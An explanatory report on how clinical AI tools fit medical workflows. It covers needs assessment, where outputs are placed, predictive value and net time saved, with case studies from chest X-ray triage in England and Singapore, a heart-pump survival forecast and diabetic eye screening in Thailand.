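# Fitting Clinical AI into Medical Work: Needs Assessment, Placement, and Time Savings versus Accuracy

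## What is clinical AI, and what does it mean for it to fit a workflow?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to support patient care. Machine learning programs pick up patterns from examples, such as thousands of labelled X-rays, instead of following rules written by a person. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) estimated from a survey of 2,203 US hospitals that 81% used some kind of AI in 2025, counting administrative jobs such as billing. Yet Abd-Alrazaq, Solaiman and colleagues, in *Hype vs Reality in the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Workflows*, judged real-world uptake limited. These findings can both be true because a hospital can have a tool that few of its doctors use. Whether doctors use it depends partly on how often it is right and partly on how well it fits into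 their working day.

### The main kinds

The largest group of authorised products reads medical images. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) found that 78% of the AI devices authorised by the FDA, the American regulator, by December 2025 belonged to radiology. For example, qXR, made by the Indian company Qure.ai, checks chest X-rays for 29 kinds of abnormality. It can do so within 30 seconds of the exposure, according to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation in the Scottish health service. Hospitals can use the result to help read the image or to sort cases by urgency, known as triage.

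Risk alerts use data from the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read and write patient records. For instance, the Epic Sepsis Model estimates which hospital patients have or will soon have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns staff about them. In the American survey, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness.

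Other tools produce text. An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts a clinical note with the history, findings and plan for the doctor to correct and sign. Message drafting tools suggest replies to messages that patients send through the hospital's online portal. If a patient asks whether to take a tablet with food, for example, a nurse can edit the suggested reply instead of writing one from scratch. Richwine and colleagues found scribes at 73% of hospitals and message drafting at 42%.

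Language-model advisers answer questions that doctors type in, such as which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. OpenEvidence, a widely used adviser, draws on medical journals for its answers. The company estimates that 40% of American doctors use it daily, according to *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, which O'Reilly (2026) wrote for the American Medical Association (AMA).

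### One X-ray, from request to treatment

A workflow is the sequence of tasks, people, tools and handovers involved in delivering a piece of care. Software assumes a workflow, whether or not its makers thought about one, because the order of its screens implies an order of work. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses, describes two cases where the software's workflow didn't match the real one. Some hospitals introduced barcode scanners so that nurses would check each patient's wristband before giving a drug. The wristbands were awkward to reach, so some nurses scanned spare barcodes from a key ring instead, and the check lost part of its value. Few practices adopted early electronic prescribing because the systems didn't adequately support the nurses who did much of the prescribing work.

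A single chest X-ray involves many people. Suppose a patient in England sees a general practitioner (GP) about a cough that will not go away. The GP requests an X-ray and a radiographer takes it. Unless the radiographer spots something urgent, the image waits in a queue, called a worklist, until a radiologist or a specially trained radiographer interprets it and writes a report. A worrying report leads to a CT scan, a specialist clinic, a meeting of several specialists and, if the diagnosis is cancer, treatment.

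Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, timed these steps in LungIMPACT, a trial of 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts. The times below come from the days when AI did not reorder the queue.

| Step | Who acts | Median time after the X-ray | Where an AI output could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | GP | – | A scribe drafts the GP's note |
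| X-ray | Radiographer | – | A flag appears while the patient is still in the department |
| Report | Radiologist or reporting radiographer | 47 hours | A flag moves the image up the queue; marks appear on the image during reading; a second reading appears after the report |
| CT scan | Radiographer, then radiologist | 8 days | Software marks suspicious spots on the scan |
| Urgent referral | GP or hospital team | 15 days | Software drafts the referral letter |
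| Diagnosis | Specialist team | 46 days | An adviser summarises current guidelines |
| Treatment | Surgeon or cancer specialist | 72.5 days | Software outlines healthy organs so that radiotherapy can avoid them |

The rows cannot be subtracted from one another because each describes a different group. Nearly every patient had a report, but the CT figure covers only scans done within 14 days, and the diagnosis figure covers only the 289 people found to have lung cancer.

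Even within the single step of reporting, the same AI finding can reach staff in several ways. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied English hospitals that planned to use two of them. One group of hospitals labelled waiting images "critical", "high" or "standard", and staff were to look at the AI reading only after finishing their own.

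LungIMPACT tested the queue-jumping flag alone. Readers could see qXR's marks on every image, and on randomly chosen days the software also moved suspicious X-rays up the queue for immediate reporting. On those days the median wait for a report fell from 47 to 34 hours. The CT scan still came after 8 days, and the diagnosis came after 44 days instead of 46, a difference well within chance. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, explained why in UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." An earlier, smaller study by members of the same team had also changed the next step. Radiographers reported the X-ray at once and sent suspicious cases straight to a same-day CT, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

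A clinical AI tool fits a workflow when its output reaches someone who can act on it at that moment and the steps that follow can accommodate that action. Placement, the choice of when the output arrives and who receives it, is a design decision separate from the software's accuracy.

### What accuracy measures

Developers usually report the sensitivity and specificity of a tool that sorts patients. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the tool flags, and specificity is the share of well patients it leaves unflagged. But a clinician who sees a flag wants to know how likely that patient is to be ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested.

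Take 10,000 chest X-rays requested by GPs. In LungIMPACT doctors went on to diagnose lung cancer in a number of people equal to 0.6% of the X-rays, which would make 60 here. Suppose that an imaginary tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 54 of the 60 cancers and misses 6. It also flags 10% of the other 9,940 X-rays, which is 994 false alarms. The positive predictive value is 54 ÷ (54 + 994), or about 5%, so a radiologist would meet roughly 18 false alarms for each cancer. Move the same tool to a specialist clinic where one patient in five has cancer, and the figure rises to 69%. In general:

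positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

where prevalence is the share of tested people who have the disease.

In the example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% finds three more cancers in 10,000 X-rays. That matters a great deal to those three people, but no single radiologist is likely to notice it. Raising specificity by the same amount halves the false alarms, which every user would notice. Accuracy and workload are therefore hard to separate, which makes it difficult to weigh one against the other.

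Real tools can do much worse than the imaginary one. The Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, according to an evaluation that Abulibdeh and colleagues cite. Studies also often omit predictive values, the figures that bear most directly on a clinician's daily work. In *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies of tools that predict a diagnosis, a risk or a response to treatment, and found that few reported predictive values.

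### Bought, made available, used

The "adoption" of a tool can mean that an organisation has bought it, that staff have access to it, or that clinicians are using it on patients.

The English programme that Ramsay and colleagues followed shows how far apart the first two can be. In July 2023 the government launched a £21 million fund for chest AI at 66 hospital trusts, and the organisers expected signed contracts by that November. In the three regional networks that the researchers examined most closely, contracts were signed in March, May and September 2024. Staff then had to connect the software to each trust's imaging systems and get it through each trust's safety approvals. The tools were working in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* later described the technology as available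 in half of England's trusts. This describes access but does not show on how many X-rays a radiologist consulted the AI reading. Ramsay and colleagues could not study day-to-day use because the delays had pushed it beyond the end of their fieldwork.

American surveys show signs of a similar gap between access and use. Richwine and colleagues found ambient scribes at 73% of hospitals. Of the nearly 1,700 physicians who answered the AMA's 2026 survey, 28% said they used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes. For replies to patients' portal messages, the figures were 42% of hospitals and 19% of physicians. The two surveys covered different populations with different questions, so the difference doesn't measure how many physicians leave available tools unused. A hospital also counts as a user even if only one department has the tool running.

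The strictest measure is the use rate, the share of eligible cases in which clinicians use the tool's output. There is little evidence on it. Waldock and colleagues report that six of their 50 studies gave use rates, between 45% and 89%, but elsewhere in the article they state that no study documented adoption rates, so the range is best treated as provisional.

### Net time saved

A tool that works fast does not necessarily save time, because its user has to wait for the output, check it and sometimes put it right. Net time saved is what remains after those costs:

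net time saved = time by hand − (waiting + checking + share of outputs needing repair × time per repair)

Suppose a doctor takes 300 seconds to write a note by hand. With an AI scribe, the doctor waits 60 seconds for the draft and spends 150 seconds checking it. One draft in ten needs a repair that takes 200 seconds, which adds 20 seconds to the average note. The total is 230 seconds, so the doctor saves 70 seconds per note, or about 23 minutes over 20 notes. Counting only the 60-second wait would put the saving at 240 seconds per note, more than three times as much.

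The formula accounts for accuracy through the share of outputs that need repair. If that share rose from 10% to 45%, the time saving would disappear. Within the range of the example, though, speed matters more, because halving the wait saves 30 seconds a note while halving the repairs saves 10. Checking takes the most time, and a doctor can always save time by checking less. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, saves time in this way by reducing scrutiny.

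For risk alerts, the first term is often zero. A sepsis warning usually replaces no task a nurse was already doing, so each warning takes time, which is worthwhile only if it prevents later work or harm. Net time saved refers to clinicians' working time, while LungIMPACT measured how long patients waited. A tool can shorten either one without changing the other.

### Why developers have concentrated on accuracy

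Of the 50 studies in the review by Waldock and colleagues, 32 reported only technical performance, with nothing on workflow, use by clinicians or patient outcomes. Three studies reported how long decisions took. The review's tallies conflict, since its section on bias gives the number of purely technical studies as 46. Its entry rules also favoured technical studies, because a study had to report accuracy to be included but did not have to report time or use. Those rules are unlikely to fully explain the imbalance, though, because researchers could have reported all three.

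Regulated devices show the same pattern. Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of the 1,357 authorised devices to a trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial registry. The main endpoint was accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health in 28 of those trials, and a process measure such as workflow efficiency in three. The count leaves out trials registered elsewhere, such as LungIMPACT.

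The emphasis has a practical reason. A developer can measure sensitivity on stored images without entering a hospital, and 38 of the 50 studies in the review relied on such retrospective data. Net time saved and use rates can be measured only once clinicians are working with the tool.

Clinicians care about accuracy as well as time and workflow. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one developer, and concluded that adoption relies on meeting clinical needs and integrating smoothly into the workflow. Their interviewees valued both saved time and more reliable diagnosis. In the AMA survey, physicians expected the greatest gains in diagnostic accuracy and work efficiency, and 88% called robust validation of safety and efficacy important for wider adoption. The claim to be tested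 is only that, among tools already accurate enough to be useful, time savings and workflow fit can matter more to adoption than a few more points of sensitivity or specificity.

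## How do developers find out what clinicians need?

Needs assessment means finding out, before building or buying a tool, which problem its users have and under what conditions they work. A thorough assessment has about nine steps. The team chooses a candidate problem, lists everyone the tool would affect, interviews some of those people, watches them work, and maps and times the steps of the job. Then it looks for a decision that could change, tries out rough concepts, writes down the users, the setting and a measure of success, and decides whether the job needs AI. Much of the research on these steps consists of studies with a dozen or two participants, which are good at uncovering problems but poor at showing how common those problems are.

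### Choosing a candidate problem

Some developers start with a problem that clinicians bring to them. *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (Guhan, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2023 with about 20 developers whose software uses cameras, microphones and wearable sensors to pick up signs of conditions such as autism, depression and Tourette syndrome. Developer 17 said that when clinicians come with a specific problem, the company spends an hour or two asking what they want to accomplish, who will use the tool and how those people will get to it, before deciding where to put it in the workflow. This takes little time and keeps the team focused on a real problem. But clinicians who approach a company usually suspect already that its product can help, so the company is unlikely to hear about problems that call for something else.

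Other teams start from a dataset or a technical capability and look for a use. Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples*, write that data scientists then usually propose things clinicians do not want, while clinicians propose things nobody can build. Their team had records from 39 intensive care units in 18 hospitals and had not yet decided what to build with them. It brought together six data scientists, six specialists in how people use computers and ten healthcare experts, most of them intensive-care doctors and nurses.

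The team held two brainstorming workshops. The first started from clinicians' needs alone, and the second added a list of things AI can do, with examples of products that are useful even at moderate accuracy. The second workshop produced more ideas that were feasible, likely to be acceptable to clinicians and of medium or high value to them. One was to predict the availability of medicines so that staff could order ahead. The team ran only one pair of workshops, and practice from the first may explain part of the improvement.

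A team largely decides how accurate its tool must be when it chooses which problem to solve. A nurse can correct an order based on a wrong forecast of drug supplies, but a patient may lose the chance of an operation if a forecast of survival after heart surgery is wrong. If the problem tolerates moderate accuracy, saving time can matter more than making the tool more accurate.

Starting from users' wishes has a drawback because people rarely ask for something they have never seen. Developer 7 in the interviews argued that researchers should collect data that clinicians "don't even know that they will want". But the more novel a tool's findings are, the more likely clinicians are to distrust them, according to Guhan and colleagues. The list of capabilities in the intensive-care workshops partly addresses this drawback by letting clinicians react to possibilities they would not have thought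 of.

### Listing everyone the tool touches

A tool for radiologists also affects people who don't use it. Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Healthcare AI*, mapped the path of an image from request to treatment. Along that path, a coordinator assigns images to radiologists, and the clinician who requested an image sometimes looks at it before there is a report. Intensive-care doctors, for instance, check an X-ray immediately to see whether a feeding tube is in the right place. A developer who considered only radiologists would miss this early look, when an AI reading might be useful.

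Developers also need to hear from patients, whom they often leave out. The developers Guhan and colleagues interviewed mostly pictured clinicians as their users. Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024) asked patients directly in *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?* They wrote an interactive story about a pregnancy with a risk of pre-eclampsia, a condition of persistent high blood pressure, and let readers choose how much to involve an imaginary AI. It could stay out of the decision, supply predictions on request, recommend options, or decide almost on its own. Twelve women who had been pregnant in the previous three years went through the story and gave interviews, and another 15 answered online. Preferences varied with the person and the situation, and Kim and colleagues suggest that these may change over time. Because the tools were fictional, the study cannot show how many patients would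 accept a real one, but the varied preferences show the risk of letting a single doctor speak for patients in general.

A list of this kind leaves out who has the authority to act on the tool's output and who will have to type in the data. To find that out, a team has to talk to people and watch them work.

### What interviews bring out

A chest X-ray project in Singapore shows how much a team can learn by asking people whether they have a problem. In January 2025, a public primary care clinic began running every chest X-ray through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial image reader. If the software labelled an image normal, the doctor could review it and act at once, and a radiologist's report followed by the next day. If it labelled the image abnormal, a radiologist gave it a priority report the same day. Doctors could override either route. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences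 With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (2026), Kuang, Fong and colleagues spoke to 20 of the 31 doctors who had used the system at least once.

The doctors disagreed about whether the clinic needed the AI. Radiologists normally report on the clinic's X-rays in about an hour. One doctor said reports could take two or three hours on busy days, and worried that an urgent case might be waiting in the queue. He felt the AI filled a gap. Another called a wait of an hour and a half "not too bad for polyclinic", and a third saw no need to change the way he worked. A fourth said the AI had little effect on his work because he ordered perhaps two chest X-rays a day for the 40-odd patients he saw.

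Kuang and colleagues conclude that doctors' willingness to try the tool depended on whether they understood its purpose and saw a need for it. Whether they kept using it depended more on its accuracy and usefulness in practice. This only partly supports the idea that time outweighs accuracy. The doctors valued sending home patients with normal X-rays sooner, but some also wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity before they would trust it. The clinic had set the software to miss as little as possible, which gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7% in local testing. Doctors noticed that it "tend[ed] to overcall", and some preferred to wait for the radiologist when it flagged an image, so false alarms used up the time the tool might have saved.

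Whether the AI saved time also depended on doctors' confidence in their own reading of X-rays. Doctors who were used to acting before the radiologist's report found that the AI sped up care, while less confident doctors waited for the report anyway, some because they feared legal consequences. The AI therefore saved time mainly for doctors who already had the skill to act without the report.

These interviews took place after the launch. If the clinic's managers had asked several of the same questions a few months earlier, they could have learned that some staff saw no problem with reporting times. Only doctors who used the tool were eligible, so the study leaves out any who ignored it entirely. A doctor from the research team conducted the interviews at the clinic, which may have softened criticism. The study does not report how many doctors held each view.

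A more general weakness of interviews is that people do not always know or say what drives their behaviour. Developer 19, whom Guhan and colleagues interviewed, said that physicians tend to ask for very high performance. In this developer's experience, however, they are very likely to adopt a tool that is slightly worse than a human if it saves them a lot of time, and unlikely to adopt an excellent one that slows them down. Developer 19 also described physicians who wanted software to copy their own practice even after learning that their diagnoses, or the outlines they drew on images, fell outside the range of other doctors' work.

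If Developer 19 is right, interviews make accuracy look more important to adoption than it is. But this is one developer's impression, most tools in the field were at an early stage, and Guhan and colleagues did not check it against usage records. Choice experiments, which make people trade one feature against another, reduce the problem but don't remove it, because participants are still answering questions about hypothetical products.

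### Watching the work and timing it

In contextual inquiry, a researcher watches people do their work where it happens and asks questions as they go. This reveals habits that people would not mention because they consider them normal or would rather not admit to them. One example is the nurses who scanned spare barcodes from a key ring instead of patients' wristbands. No procedure manual would have described this practice, and a manager might not have known about it.

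Observation is slow, though, and requires permission, which some hospitals refuse. A few days on a ward may not include the rare emergency the tool is meant for, and staff may behave more carefully when a stranger is taking notes.

The team then turns its notes into a map that shows each step, who performs it, what information that person needs and how long it takes. The team uses these durations to separate working time from waiting time and to establish how long the work takes by hand, which it needs to calculate net time saved. According to Yildirim and colleagues, a plain X-ray takes minutes to read and a CT or MRI scan takes 10 to 20 minutes, but the report may arrive days or a week after the scan. Software that takes a minute off each reading helps the patient only if radiologists spend the spare minutes on the backlog.

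The LungIMPACT trial shows why such a map is useful. Most of the patient's wait came after the report, so faster reporting alone barely shortened it. But a map of average times hides variation. In Singapore, the average wait was only an hour, but the doctor who worried about reporting delays was talking about the busiest days.

### A full example: deciding who gets a heart pump

A ventricular assist device is an implanted pump that does part of the heart's work. For many people with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, it is the only chance of a longer life, but many patients die soon after the operation. Software that predicts how long a patient would survive with the pump therefore seems obviously useful. *Unremarkable AI* (Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman, 2019) describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to design such a tool around the way doctors actually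 decide.

The group began with fieldwork at three hospitals, published in 2016. Cardiologists and surgeons saw most patients as textbook cases and felt no need for help from a computer. They made their decisions on ward rounds, in corridor conversations and in team meetings, rarely in front of a screen. The hospitals were also strongly hierarchical. Senior doctors made the decisions, while nurse practitioners, social workers and coordinators did most of the work on computers. When senior doctors wanted advice, they trusted their colleagues much more than software.

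To use a conventional prediction tool, a doctor has to open it on a computer and enter the patient's details. Whether the tool was at the bedside or in an office, a senior doctor would have had to recognise that a case was difficult, stop, walk to the computer and then believe the answer. The fieldwork suggested that doctors would rarely even open the tool. Higher accuracy would not have solved this, because doctors who never open a tool do not find out how accurate it is.

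The researchers then asked which decisions a prediction could change. If most cases really were straightforward, the tool could be useful only in the few where its forecast conflicted with the doctors' judgement. They wanted doctors to come across the forecast during their existing work, and they wanted it to slow doctors down only when there was a disagreement worth discussing.

The researchers chose the regular meeting where the whole team reviews candidates for a pump, because most of the people involved attend, they are making a decision together, and a computer is already running. Such meetings are common because American implant centres must take a multidisciplinary approach to these patients. The researchers designed a program that fills in the meeting's slides with a patient's data from the EHR. It puts a small line chart of the patient's predicted survival, along with the most likely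 causes of death, in the top right corner of one slide. Doctors could pass over the chart if it matched their judgment, but if it didn't, everyone in the room would see the difference, and a nurse could point to the chart instead of contradicting a surgeon.

The slides also gave staff a reason to want the program. A survival forecast, like a sepsis alert, saves no time by itself, but the design attached it to slide preparation, a chore that people were glad to lose and that the hospitals could not bill for. At two of the hospitals, people with little or no medical training prepared the material, and senior doctors complained that it was full of irrelevant data.

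To assess the design, Yang and colleagues returned to two of the original hospitals and added a new one. The smallest of the three implanted about 40 pumps a year and the largest more than 100. The researchers interviewed nine cardiologists or surgeons and eight other team members, each for at least an hour. At two of the hospitals, a doctor presented the new slides in a real meeting, using an invented patient.

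None of the interviewees objected to a forecast in the meeting. The nurse practitioners and coordinators were enthusiastic about the slide generator, partly because slides could give weight to their concerns. They saw more of patients' lives after surgery than the surgeons did, and often felt that senior doctors did not listen when they raised doubts about quality of life.

The visits also revealed practical obstacles. One hospital held its meeting at a 40-seat table, where most people could not read the small projected image. They relied on printouts instead, so almost nobody would have seen a chart in the corner of the screen.

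Another hospital had already tried bringing forecasts into its meetings. For about a year, a nurse practitioner typed in the data for every patient. The staff gave up when two journal articles reported that the model was badly miscalibrated, meaning that its predicted risks did not match what happened to patients. The hospital's EHR also contained four other prediction models that clinicians had never used, because each required them to enter all the patient's data by hand. This history is some of the most useful evidence in the study because it shows that either manual data entry or doubts about accuracy can stop clinicians from using a model.

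Clinicians raised accuracy again as soon as they saw the new chart. They asked whether clinical trials had validated the model, and some considered it unethical to discuss an unvalidated one. Several wanted evidence from their own hospital's patients. They also wanted to know which factors behind a poor forecast they could treat. A prediction model does not normally show this, because a factor can help predict an outcome without causing it. Yang and colleagues give the example of umbrellas, which help predict rain even though taking them away would not prevent it.

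The main limitation was that the patients were invented. Each presentation ended in a long, awkward silence, and clinicians explained that they could not judge someone they had never met. Some took the survival forecast to mean that a pump would be futile, while others took the same forecast as a reason to operate immediately. They were also unsure what an expected survival of 21 days "now" meant when nobody would operate on the day of the meeting. One surgeon described a factor that no forecast of this kind includes. Hospitals and insurers compare a surgical team's deaths with the expected number, so after several bad outcomes the team may avoid high-risk patients for a while.

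The researchers wanted to see whether doctors would ignore the chart when it agreed with them and pause when it did not, but none of the hospitals would let them show forecasts for patients then under consideration. Yang and colleagues describe a circular problem in which clinicians cannot judge a design without a validated model, but validating a model on new patients requires a design that already works. A silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients but clinicians do not see its output, can test the model before the design is ready. The study gives good reason to think doctors would see a forecast in the meeting, but it has no data on whether they would keep using the slides or make better decisions with them.

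### Trying out rough concepts

Before anyone trains a model, a team can show clinicians a sketch of what it would do. In the intensive-care project, Yildirim and colleagues narrowed their ideas to 12 and examined each in a third workshop. For each idea, they recorded how accurate the model would have to be, when a clinician would see its output, what data it needed and what an error would lead to. They also made a worksheet that separated the data, the model's reasoning and the form of the output. Using it, they found data that were too unreliable to use and considered whether a simpler version of an idea would also be valuable.

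The team then chose one idea to sketch. Hospitals have a protocol for checking whether patients on a ventilator are ready to breathe without it, and the proposed tool would predict which patients were eligible for the check. The team showed its sketches to 11 clinicians in four workshops. The clinicians found the idea valuable and gave detailed requirements for the screen, the model and the data. At this stage a change takes an afternoon of drawing, whereas later it may mean collecting new data and retraining the model.

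The radiology project used the same approach for software that combines images and text. Yildirim and colleagues explored possible uses in seven long discussions, four with a chest radiologist and three with a general practitioner, and turned them into four concepts. The software would draft a report, mark a report's findings on the image, answer searches and questions about an image, or pick out highlights from a patient's earlier scans. Thirteen radiologists and other clinicians from outside the team reviewed the concepts. They thought the tools would be valuable if they were accurate enough and fit their workflow. They preferred tools with a defined function to a box where they could type any question.

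Favourable reactions to a sketch are weak evidence that clinicians will use the finished tool. Clinicians responded warmly in the heart-pump, intensive-care and radiology projects, but approving a sketch does not require them to wait for its output, check it or explain its mistakes to a patient. Objections are more informative, because a clinician who can already see why a concept would not work on a night shift is probably right.

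### Writing it down, and what the rules require

The results of this work should end up in a short document that names the users, the setting and the measure of success. Manufacturers of medical devices have to produce something similar for regulators. The international usability standard is IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020. It starts with a "use specification", a summary of who will use the device, on whom, where and how. Applied to the heart-pump chart, it might look like this:

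| Element | Entry for the heart-pump chart |
|---|---|
| Medical indication | End-stage heart failure |
| Patient population | People whom a hospital is considering for a pump |
| Part of the body the device touches | None, because the device is software |
| User profile | Cardiologists and surgeons who decide; nurse practitioners, coordinators and social workers who prepare and discuss cases |
| Use environment | Regular team meeting, with slides on a projector or on paper and some seats too far from the screen to read it |
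| Operating principle | Takes data from the EHR, predicts survival and draws a line chart on a slide |

Fieldwork supplied the most useful entries. Without it, a developer might have written "cardiologist" as the user and "hospital" as the environment, and the plan would have been wrong in important ways. Under the standard, the manufacturer then identifies errors users could make and the harm that might follow, tests the interface during design, and evaluates the finished version.

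In its 2016 guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, the FDA advises manufacturers to identify "critical tasks", those in which a mistake or omission could cause serious harm, and lists contextual inquiry and interviews among the ways to find them. For the final test, it recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. The chance that at least one of the 15 makes a particular mistake is 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵) if one user in ten makes it, but only 14% if one in a hundred does.

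England's National Health Service (NHS) has its own checklist for buyers, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. It covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, data exchange with other systems, and usability and accessibility. The form introduced in 2021 included questions about whether the supplier had involved users in development and mapped their journeys to see how the product fitted in. Of the three sets of rules, this comes closest to a needs assessment, but a supplier can involve users thoroughly and still be working on a problem that few of them have.

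The standard and the FDA's guidance exist to prevent harm. A manufacturer can satisfy both with a tool that clinicians can use safely but don't want, and neither requires it to show that the tool saves time overall. Developers therefore have to choose how to measure success. For the heart-pump slides, sensible measures would include the minutes staff spend preparing each meeting, the share of cases in which the chart appears, and the number of disagreements that lead to a longer discussion. The team would need to record preparation time before introducing the software, since nobody can reconstruct it reliably afterwards. It should also decide in advance what result would make it stop.

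### Deciding whether the job needs AI

Some needs require only ordinary software. Copying test results from a patient's record into a slide takes no machine learning, and much of the enthusiasm for the heart-pump design was for that part. A hospital could have built the slide generator without the chart and still saved the preparation time, but it would have lost the second opinion in difficult cases, which was the project's original purpose. For the ventilator idea, a program that checks the protocol's entry criteria may do as well as a prediction if the criteria are precise and the record contains the necessary data.

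Developers can answer part of this question with simple arithmetic. Kuang and colleagues counted 587 chest X-rays at a clinic in Singapore between 8 May and 18 July 2025, or about eight a day. The software labelled 177 of them normal, which is two or three a day. By default, doctors could send only those patients home without waiting for the radiologist. The wait was normally about an hour, so the direct gain was at most two or three hours of patients' waiting a day across the clinic, and much less of the doctors' time.

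That estimate leaves out the other way the software might help, which is by speeding up radiologists' reports. Several doctors thought reports had become faster since the launch, perhaps because radiologists were now seeing abnormal images first, but the study did not measure reporting times. An earlier report could matter a great deal to a patient with a collapsed lung, and one doctor had heard of a case where the software had detected one. The clinic has to weigh this benefit against the licence, the staff training and the work of recalling patients if the next day's report shows that the AI and the doctor were both wrong. The balance depends heavily on how often reports take three hours instead of one, which the clinic could have counted from its own records before buying the software.

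## What does testing in a working clinic reveal that laboratory tests miss?

A needs assessment describes the work before the tool arrives, but using the tool changes that work, and clinicians may choose differently when a real patient depends on the choice. Two studies from the early 2020s showed both effects. In Thailand, software that read eye photographs accurately sometimes slowed nurses down. In Toronto, doctors who liked a machine's treatment plans in a simulation chose them less often for patients they were about to treat.

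### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy that can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, so meeting the target would have taken 2.7 million screenings a year, or 13,500 per specialist.

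Google had built software that could find signs of the disease in a photograph with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the software at 11 clinics, visiting regularly over eight months (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

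Before the software was introduced, a nurse photographed the patient's retinas, made a first judgement and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist, who usually worked elsewhere. If the eyes looked normal, the nurse typically emailed the pictures in a batch covering several weeks of patients, and the answers came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent worrying pictures by instant message and heard back within days, occasionally within hours. A patient photographed early in a batch could also wait weeks for it to be sent, which may be why the magazine put the whole process at up to 10 weeks.

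Most nurses felt able to tell whether the disease was present but did not know how to grade its severity, and they hoped to learn from the software. Several also wanted to use its results to support their readings when doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one said. These hopes had little to do with saving time.

With the software, the nurse took and uploaded the photographs, waited for the result, and could then immediately tell the patient whether to see a specialist. If the software could not grade a photograph, the study's rules required a referral to an ophthalmologist. This rule made medical sense because a referred patient is not a missed case, but it burdened patients and nurses.

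Nurses often worked in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of their photographs for falling below a set quality. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share at between 8% and 39%. Patients with rejected photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they believed the eyes were healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures, hoping the software would accept them.

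The software also needed an internet connection to process the images, and several clinics had a slow one. One nurse described patients who had been waiting since 6 a.m. while the clinic screened only 10 people in two hours, or one every 12 minutes. Nurses in the programme could photograph dozens of people an hour. The software could shorten a patient's wait for a result by weeks, but it could also add minutes of waiting and fixing problems to the nurse's work, and so take more of the nurse's time than it saved.

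None of this would show up in a test on stored, good-quality photographs. Experiences also differed between clinics. Beede told the magazine about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

Poor photographs are also a problem outside Thailand. The Hospitalist reported on an American study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics used a trained photographer, while in primary care medical assistants took the pictures. Developers who want fewer rejections may therefore gain as much from training staff or improving the lighting as from improving the model.

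### What changed, and what later studies found

The Google team changed the rules during the study so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip, but it returned to the specialists some of the reading that the software was supposed to take over. The team also considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect photographs.

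*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) then reported the software's accuracy in live use. Nine Thai primary care sites screened 7,651 eligible patients with it between December 2018 and March 2020, so the study probably overlapped with Beede's fieldwork. For sight-threatening disease, the software had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. The retinal specialists who checked its readings had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

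The accuracy reported from the laboratory therefore held up in the clinics where Beede's team found so many problems. Better accuracy on gradable photographs would not have sped up uploads or prevented wasted journeys. The sites referred 31.5% of patients for eye disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight combined, so the figure does not show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph.

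In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the results, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected workflow benefits "implied but unproven". These included that patients would be more likely to keep a specialist appointment if they heard the result on the spot, and that the software would free human graders for other work. They added that a patient with a correct result might still find no specialist available.

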